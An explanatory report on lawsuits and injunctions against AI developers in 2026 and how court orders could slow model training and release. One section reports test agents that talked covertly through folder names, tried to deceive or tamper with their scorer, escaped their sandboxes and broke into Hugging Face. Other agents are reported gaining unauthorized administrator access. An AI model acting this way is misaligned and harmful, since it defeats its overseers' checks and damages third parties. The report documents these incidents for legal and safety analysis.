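# Court orders and regulatory remedies against AI developers, and their effect on the pace of development

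## What remedies are, and why courts are being asked to slow AI developers

A remedy is what a court or regulator orders to stop, repair or punish a breach of law. Remedies against AI developers include fines and orders to stop training a model, destroy a model, replace the company's leaders or let outside inspectors in. The remedies that matter most for the pace of AI progress are those against frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One of them, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, became a frequent target of lawsuits by US states during 2026.

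Until the middle of that year, the plaintiffs complained mostly about what chatbots did to their users. Since then, some have asked judges for orders governing how a developer trains and tests unreleased models. They rely mostly on law that is older than the technology, so judges have to apply doctrines developed in cases about polluted rivers, telephone monopolies and false advertising. It is not yet clear how well these doctrines fit AI development.

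### Liability and remedy

If a court finds a defendant liable, meaning that the defendant broke the law, it must separately decide what to order as a remedy. A judge who finds that a factory poisoned a river may order the owner to compensate the fishermen downstream, install filters, close the plant, or do some combination of these. A plaintiff who wins is usually entitled to compensation for proven losses, but the judge has discretion to refuse or narrow an order that would make the defendant change its conduct. An AI developer could therefore lose a case, pay compensation, and go on training models as before.

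Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, shows the difference between theories of liability and remedies. The state filed it on June 1, 2026, on ten theories of liability, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The remedies it seeks are civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, disgorgement and an injunction, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Only the injunction would directly govern OpenAI's conduct.

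The main terms are these.

| Term | Meaning | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A court order to do something or to stop doing it, enforceable by penalties for contempt of court | A judge forbids a company to test hacking software on machines with an internet connection |
| Preliminary injunction | An injunction that applies while the court decides the case; Florida's term is "temporary injunction" | The judge forbids those tests until the trial is over |
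| Structural remedy | An order that changes a company's ownership, corporate form or leadership instead of a single practice | A judge makes a company sell a subsidiary |
| Consent decree | A settlement that a court adopts as its own order and can enforce | In 1982 AT&T settled a US antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies |
| Continuing jurisdiction | A court's retained power to supervise and enforce its order after judgment | For years afterwards the AT&T judge ruled on which businesses the separated companies could enter |
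| Monitor | An outside person or body with the task of checking that a company obeys an order | A committee of three computer experts checked Microsoft's compliance after its antitrust case |
| Disgorgement | An order to give up gains obtained through wrongdoing | A company hands over its profits from a falsely advertised drug |
| Model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement | An order to destroy a model that a developer trained on unlawfully obtained data | A photo app destroys face-recognition software that it built from customers' pictures without permission |
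| Transparency remedy | An order to disclose information, admit auditors, or publish research or models | A developer gives a state its records of safety tests |

Plaintiffs usually ask for several remedies at once. A monitor or a court's continuing jurisdiction does not restrict a company by itself, but either can determine whether the company obeys an injunction when outsiders would otherwise have no way to check compliance.

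### Orders before trial

A large civil case can take years, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time. A plaintiff who wants to affect a model now in training therefore has to ask for a preliminary injunction, before anyone has decided whether the defendant broke the law. The US Supreme Court stated the usual federal test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that:

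- it will probably win the case (likely success);
- without the order it will probably suffer harm that money cannot later put right (irreparable harm);
- the harm it faces outweighs what the order would cost the defendant (the balance of hardships);
- the order would serve the public interest.

Courts consider the pace of development mainly when they weigh the balance of hardships and the public interest. A developer can argue that no later payment would make up for months of lost research, and that the public would wait longer for any benefits of the next model. The plaintiff can answer that the danger is greatest during those same months. In federal court, a private plaintiff must normally also put up security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves to be a mistake, and the sum could be very large when the defendant is a frontier developer.

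State courts have their own tests, which can be easier for a government to meet than for a private plaintiff. California judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win against which side would suffer more in the meantime. If a public body sues under a statute that provides for injunctions and shows a reasonable probability of winning, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by proving that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. In 2020 a California appeal court applied this test in upholding a preliminary injunction against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft over the employment status of their drivers, which was the basis of their whole business. California also excuses its public bodies from posting security. Florida appeal courts have presumed irreparable harm where a public body sues to enforce a law that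 protects the public.

### Who can sue

Standing is the right to bring a particular case. In federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury of its own that the defendant caused and a court order could redress. A fear shared with everyone else is normally not enough, which is a serious obstacle for people who want to sue over the general dangers of AI. In 2025 Hunt, an AI safety advocate living in Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. According to Midpage's case summary, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), he alleged harm to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety. OpenAI moved to dismiss, arguing among other things that the court lacked jurisdiction, which is how defendants usually challenge standing.

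State attorneys general are in a much stronger position because they sue on behalf of the public, under statutes that authorize them to, and need not show that they were injured themselves. They can also investigate before suing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 and then served it with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

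Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can sue and in some cases issue orders of their own. Competitors can sue under antitrust and false-advertising law when a rival's unlawful conduct damages their business. These roles sometimes overlap. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, sued as an early OpenAI donor in *Musk v. Altman* over the company's change of corporate form.

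California's Unfair Competition Law, one of two bodies of law that recur in the cases against OpenAI, prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A breach of almost any other statute counts as "unlawful", so a plaintiff can base a claim on, for example, an anti-hacking law. The attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue, and they cannot collect the penalties.

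Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something a whole community shares, such as clean air or a safe road. In California, it must affect a considerable number of people at once, and public officials can sue to abate it, which means ending the condition or making the defendant pay to clean it up. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld an order making paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a judgment against the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled its products once it sold them.

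### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It gave ExploitGym, a standard set of hacking tasks, to tens of thousands of agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself over many steps. Each agent had its own sandbox, an environment that OpenAI intended to seal off from the other agents and the internet. Over several days, hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

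The most detailed outside account comes from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. The sandboxes shared one service, an internal store called Artifactory from which agents could install software. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in the store and turned it into a message board by writing messages in folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13.

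Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the "flag", the data that proves a successful hack. They also wrongly inferred that the automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had obtained by another route. Many then worked together to find ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and about 700 agents took part. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Some joined even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

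Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers and estimates that the intrusion into its systems lasted about two and a half days, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing.

METR's account is good evidence about those few days but little else. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report noted otherwise. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and they described these agents as often unreliable.

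California alleges a much longer series of events. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the Hugging Face attack as one of several. The others it alleges include attacks on a foreign government's health databases and on OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents gained administrator-level access. California also alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code, in May and June. METR examined none of this.

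According to the state, OpenAI privately admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count does not show how serious each episode was, but it matters for the remedy. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so a plaintiff has to persuade the judge that the conduct is likely to recur, which is easier to argue with 80 episodes than with one.

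### From products to development

The earlier lawsuits treated the chatbot as a defective or falsely advertised product. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Florida alleged in its June complaint that ChatGPT gave users dangerous medical advice, helped some of them plan killings, and offered instructions to children considering suicide. Suitable remedies for such claims are warnings, age limits, changes to the chatbot's behavior, or a ban on offering it in a state.

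None of those would have prevented the July attack. Even if a court had banned the sale of every OpenAI product, the tests would still have been lawful. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as a research prototype for internal use that the company did not intend to release. A coalition of state attorneys general said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, but OpenAI's account contradicts this. California alleges that during training and experiments, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections that it builds into its public models. Hugging Face was harmed because the agents attacked its computers, regardless of whether it had ever used ChatGPT.

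Plaintiffs adjusted quickly. On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, in the case it had already brought over ChatGPT. The next day Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company had broken the state's computer crime statute. California Attorney General Bonta announced the state's suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), where he described the wrong as "developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards.

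Basing the nuisance claim on OpenAI's conduct in the laboratory removes one of the claim's weaknesses. A drugmaker can say that it had no control over its pills after selling them, but OpenAI was running its own models on its own systems. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, with too little supervision, in an environment with known kinds of flaws. OpenAI also cannot simply blame the agents, because a California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm" a plaintiff alleges. OpenAI can still contest causation and foreseeability, and LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is hard if the company learned of the break-in from the victim.

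LASST also has to establish standing. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, gave that as the reason for going ahead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST claims it was injured because it diverted dozens of hours of staff time from other projects to brief officials and the public about the incident. This theory has some legal support, since California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organization can sue under the Unfair Competition Law based on diverted staff time.

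OpenAI calls the LASST suit completely without merit. In reply to California, it says the state appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). It also says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The point about other laboratories has some support, since METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). What other laboratories do is a weak defense to liability, however, because a common practice can still be unlawful. The new safeguards matter more to the remedy, because if they work, a judge has less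 reason to think the harm will recur.

Plaintiffs can sue over AI development without asking a court to halt it. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI could comply by isolating its tests properly, however much time and engineering that took, and continue the research. Florida's request would make the development of new models conditional on independent oversight. How much that slowed OpenAI would depend on who the overseers were and what they had the power to refuse.

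## How a legal order changes the speed of research and release

A legal order can slow an AI developer's research, its releases, or both. Research pace is how fast the developer's best internal model improves. Deployment pace is how fast more capable models reach customers or the public. The two can differ even without an order, because developers often finish models months before releasing them and never release some. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published charts that included internal models from August, September and November. It had released none of them, and the November model scored well above its best public one, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

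### How orders reach research and release

Orders affect pace through seven main channels.

| Channel | Effect on research pace | Effect on deployment pace |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | Direct | Delayed, because the developer can go on releasing models it has already finished |
| Permission to release | Indirect, through lost revenue and user feedback | Direct |
| Data | Direct, if the developer loses material it trains on | Direct only if it must also withdraw a model |
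| Computing power | Direct | Direct, because serving customers uses the same chips |
| Capital | Delayed, because less money now means fewer chips later | Delayed, for the same reason |
| Staff and management attention | Direct, if researchers do the compliance work | Direct, if the order adds checks before a release |
| Threat of an order | Variable: the developer may pause training | Variable: the developer may hold a model back or hurry it out |

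The effect of an order against training depends on what the court counts as training. Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks such as solving problems or writing code.

A limit on pretraining alone would leave a lot of room for progress. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes a smaller gain of the same kind at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses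 but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic also warns that developers under such a limit could use the wait to find better ways to train. A six-month ban on large pretraining runs might therefore delay a developer's progress by much less than six months.

A court could instead forbid all research that makes models more capable, but it would then have to define that research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt a definition for use in laws or voluntary commitments. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which would be hard to evade but would also restrict safety research. Their own version exempts some safety and product work, excludes activities that use little computing power, and errs on the side of counting too much. An overly broad definition is harder to defend in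 an injunction than in a voluntary pledge, because US federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. A company that guesses wrong about a borderline project also risks contempt of court.

An order against releasing new models doesn't stop a developer's research, and it can free up chips for that research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives illustrative figures for a hypothetical developer that uses 64% of its computing power for research on capabilities, 19% for serving customers, and another 2% for serving customers whose conversations it then uses for training. If an order barred this developer from serving any customers and it moved those chips to research, it would have roughly 30% more computing power for research, for as long as it could fund the work without customer revenue. A ban on new models only would free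 far less, since people would keep using the old ones.

The effect of an order also depends on what counts as "release". Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so an order that also barred employees from using a new model would slow research directly.

Data may matter more to research than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of the public datasets and publicly known methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, far fewer than frontier runs, so the ratio may be different at that scale. Still, the finding suggests that losing a carefully filtered dataset could set a developer back a long way unless it can rebuild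 the dataset from lawful sources.

A limit on computing power slows both training and the search for better methods, because some methods are only worthwhile at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a very large one. A developer restricted to small runs could easily discard such a technique.

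The threshold is hard to set, however. Radar Digital reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that number to define frontier models. An injunction that used the same threshold could miss some of the most capable models on the market.

Legal orders also affect the pace of development through money and staff time, but these effects are slower and harder to trace. A fine or a fall in investment reduces the number of chips a developer can buy for later years, but has little effect on a model already in training. Compliance delays research most when it requires people with scarce skills. For example, the engineers who know how to seal off a test environment are often also building the next one. Work that lawyers can do, such as answering a subpoena, doesn't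 delay experiments.

The threat of a court order can change a company's behavior before any judge rules. A developer that expects an injunction may pause a risky project, partly to show the court that an order is unnecessary. It may instead release a model early, before an injunction can block it.

### How to measure pace

Capability indices are the most direct measure. An index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

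score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the equation to all the scores at once puts models on a common scale even if they have no benchmarks in common.

On this scale, the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Dividing the gap between two models by this annual rate converts it into time. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so the leading developers were probably a few months apart.

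The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own internal index. Using METR's graph of the Anthropic index, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) estimates that it rises 29 points a year. At that rate, a gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points represents about three weeks. The estimate comes from a forum comment on a single company's index, but in a case against one developer, it is closer to what a court would need than an industry average.

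An index is an imprecise way to detect the effect of an order, because it combines different skills into one number and depends on which benchmarks its makers chose. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether they could detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. They usually could within two or three months, but when the rate hadn't changed, their method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They didn't test for slowdowns, but anyone looking for the effect of a six-month order would face similar noise.

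The trend before the order may also be unstable. The best score on the Epoch index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) separately found that three of four measures had accelerated. All three leaned towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. An analyst who extended the older, slower trend would underestimate how much progress a restrained developer had lost.

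Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 and published the company's own figures. Pachocki regards progress in prediction as the main source of new capabilities. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Gains in the finished models' measured capabilities did not speed up as much.

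The mismatch also appears in the earlier years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning.

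Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a single numerical limit would therefore treat the two companies differently.

Ho and colleagues estimate that gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability about sixfold a year. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computing power when the training method stays the same, then attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods. The result is very uncertain because estimates from the three families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International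 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year.

The same calculation can also be used to estimate roughly the effect of a freeze on computing power. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, compared with 0.55 when compute also grows. If the same proportions applied to a single developer, an order that stopped it from using more computing power but left its research alone would slow its progress by a little under half.

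Release intervals are easy to observe from outside, but they measure only the pace of deployment. They can mislead when a company changes its release habits. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress even if the underlying rate is the same. Likewise, a developer that skips two small updates and releases one large one has not necessarily slowed down.

Research pace is much harder to see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Outsiders can check such figures only if the company gives them access and lets them report what they find. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic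 redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even tests of public models are becoming less useful.

### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative. The sixfold figure comes from models across the industry rather than one firm, and leaves out growth in computing power.

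Suppose a court restrains a developer for six months. Without the order, its methods would become 6^0.5, or about 2.4, times as efficient in that time. If the order halts all research, the developer will then need about 2.4 times as much computing power to train a given model as it otherwise would have.

If research continues at half speed, the developer makes three months of progress in six months. Its methods improve by a factor of 6^0.25, or about 1.6, and full-speed research would have improved them by a further factor of 1.6.

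A ban that covers only releases leaves research roughly on schedule, but customers use a public model six months older than it would otherwise be. When the ban ends, the developer can release its latest finished model immediately, so its public models may catch up in a single step.

That last result assumes that research does not depend on releases. But the developer may lose customers to rivals with newer models, which would leave it with less money for chips and fewer conversations to learn from. If this reduced research to three-quarters of its normal speed for the six months, the developer would be six or seven weeks behind, with a shortfall of about 1.3.

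| Six-month order | Research time lost | Shortfall at sixfold a year | Shortfall at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research halted | 6 months | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Research at half speed | 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Releases banned, research unaffected | None | None | None |
| Releases banned, research at three-quarters speed | 1.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

The same delay means a larger loss of capability when progress is faster. At 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, a six-month delay would mean a loss of 14 or 15 points. For comparison, GPT-4.5 and o3 are 12 points apart on that index, though Anthropic did not test every model in the same way.

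The calculation probably overstates the lasting effect of a halt. During the halt, the developer could read its rivals' papers and receive chips it had already ordered, and it would have both when it resumed. OpenAI may be a recent example of rapid catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) suggests, without claiming certainty, that the company's pretraining loss fell suddenly because it applied two years of accumulated research all at once, after a long period of failing to scale up pretraining. If this explanation is right, a ban on large training runs that still allowed small experiments would let a developer store up improvements and use them when the ban ended.

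The delay could also be longer, because researchers may leave a company that cannot train models, and revenue lost during a ban on releases may reduce chip purchases long after the ban ends. These figures describe the delay to one developer. Whether the world's most capable model also arrives later depends on rivals that the order does not bind.

### What would have happened without the order

The effect of an order is the difference between what a developer did and what it would have done without the order. If a court bans the release of a model for six months, and the developer would have spent four of those months on safety work before releasing it, the order delays the release by only two months.

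Voluntary delay is a confounder because it is easy to mistake for the effect of a legal order. The two tend to occur together, since the same dangers that make a company hold back a model also lead officials to sue it.

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models. On September 28, the day Florida asked for a temporary injunction, the company said it was scrapping the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026). No judge had ruled on Florida's request, so no injunction caused either decision.

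The threat of legal action may still have contributed. Florida's lawsuit was almost four months old by then, and California had been investigating since August. Alarm within the AI industry also influenced the legal case, since Florida's attorney general cited it as evidence that OpenAI's models were dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the motion by pointing to the training pause. The public record does not establish how much of OpenAI's caution came from its researchers rather than its lawyers.

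By November 22, less than eight weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model is at least as capable as the one the company dropped, the cancellation delayed its public models by two months at most. If a judge had granted an injunction on September 28, observers could easily have attributed the whole delay to the court by mistake.

In the second example, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on November 24, reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of the article's more than two dozen sources said companies should stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problems were fixable. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which would stop their deployment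 while research continued.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more work on security. Anthropic was not a defendant in Florida's or California's case but held models back anyway, which suggests that OpenAI would have delayed some models even if nobody had sued it. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's executives could have read the complaints against OpenAI and worried about being sued next.

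Developers may adopt more formal restraints. Pachocki has proposed "common limits" on training that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. If OpenAI adopted such a limit and a court then imposed the same one, the order would make the limit legally enforceable but would not immediately slow development further.

The best evidence of what a developer would have done without the order is in its internal records. Release schedules and training plans from before the first threat of a lawsuit are more useful than later ones, which may already reflect legal advice. It also helps to look at how similar developers behaved and what the developer does when the order ends. A company that releases a model the next day was probably waiting for the court, but if it waits another three months, it probably had its own reasons for the delay.

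An order that changes nothing at first can still slow a developer later, because the developer no longer decides alone when to resume. OpenAI said it would restart training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Under Florida's proposal, independent overseers would also have a say, so the order would start to slow OpenAI only when the company was ready to resume but the overseers were not.

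## Injunctions against training or releasing more capable models

The most direct way for a court to slow a developer is to forbid it to train or release more capable models. In autumn 2026, Florida and a coalition of four nonprofits asked for orders of roughly this kind. California asked for an order on how OpenAI develops and tests its models. No ruling on any of the three requests had become public by early December.

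| | Florida | Four nonprofits | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and court | September 28, Highlands County circuit court | November 12, San Francisco Superior Court | November 16, San Francisco Superior Court |
| Defendants | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | OpenAI |
| Main legal basis | Deceptive trade practices and public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
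| Conduct at issue | Developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved | Developing or deploying systems more capable than the company's best on the filing date; letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research towards such systems | Developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards |
| What could continue | Development with approved guardrails | Work on systems no more capable than the existing ones | Development with adequate safeguards |
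| Duration | Until the court decides the case | From judgment, with no reported end date | From judgment, with no reported end date |

Florida is seeking its order before trial. The nonprofits and California requested injunctions in their complaints, but would have to file separate motions to get them before judgment.

### The three requests

In June, Florida sought civil penalties against OpenAI in a dispute about a consumer product, along with an order to stop the company from collecting certain data from users under 13 without parental consent, among other changes (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI then moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida called OpenAI's arguments for the move "frivolous" and an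 attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court in September. According to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026), the judge found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a breach of federal law. The judge also declined to apply "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which federal law replaces state law so fully that a state claim counts as federal from the start. The ruling settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims. The case had spent at least eight weeks in federal court, a long delay for a plaintiff that wants to affect a model in training.

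Florida moved for a temporary injunction within weeks of the return. It asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing what the state calls an "unacceptably risky product" without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reproduces an Ars Technica report. The request also covers Altman personally, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

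The motion combines this request with several about ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to keep minors in Florida off the chatbot, stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate the product is (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language and to features that prolong conversations.

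Florida's evidence for the development limit includes the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. The state also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that the incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The large number of incidents is therefore much stronger evidence that the behavior recurs than that it is dangerous.

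Four nonprofits have sued five developers: Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative, and The Alliance for Secure AI are the plaintiffs. Their lawyers include Tyler Whitmer, whose organization LASST sued OpenAI in September. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them, and concludes that the companies "must be stopped".

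According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the coalition wants two orders. One would bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best on the day of filing. The other would bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. EconoTimes mentions no exemption for safety research. It also mentions no condition that would end the freeze, such as an approved safety plan, whereas Florida's proposal gives OpenAI a way to resume work.

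In California's complaint, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, broke its own internal policies, and continued testing despite evidence that its security was inadequate. The complaint seeks abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. It also states that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth if companies develop it safely, which suggests that the injunction would require OpenAI to contain and monitor its experiments better rather than end them.

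California also says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the judge accepts this account, the state's case for close supervision would be stronger.

### Applying the injunction test to a freeze

All three plaintiffs must connect the order they want to a violation of law. Florida's deception claims may be its easiest to prove, but they mostly support orders about what OpenAI tells the public. A limit on development depends more on the nuisance claim. In June the state alleged that OpenAI had created a nuisance by releasing ChatGPT in Florida without proper safeguards, as Walker and Lotz report. OpenAI can object that experimenting on unreleased models is different from releasing a product, and that the complaint predates the July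 attack. Florida could address much of this objection by amending its complaint.

The nonprofits have to prove that each of the five companies broke the law. Their complaint opens with incidents including a false report to Philadelphia police, access to paywalled Georgia vote-count data, and an attempt to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library. These involved agents running on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A judge could find that both companies broke the law and still have no basis for restraining Google, Meta or SpaceX.

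The plaintiffs' best evidence of irreparable harm comes from the developers. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper that discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Florida relies on a statement the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made when he joined OpenAI's board in September. He said that rapid progress creates "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Florida also cites an open letter from 1,300 people working in the industry.

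Courts usually treat a company's own statements as evidence against it, but the value of these statements varies widely. Anthropic's filing bears directly on whether money could repair the harm, since a loss too large to insure is probably too large to compensate. The filing contains no estimate of how likely such a loss is. The nonprofits also quote remarks Altman made in 2015, before OpenAI began work. Some OpenAI staff signed the open letter, but that alone does not make it an admission by the company. Christiano's statement is more useful because he was joining the board and described a near-term risk.

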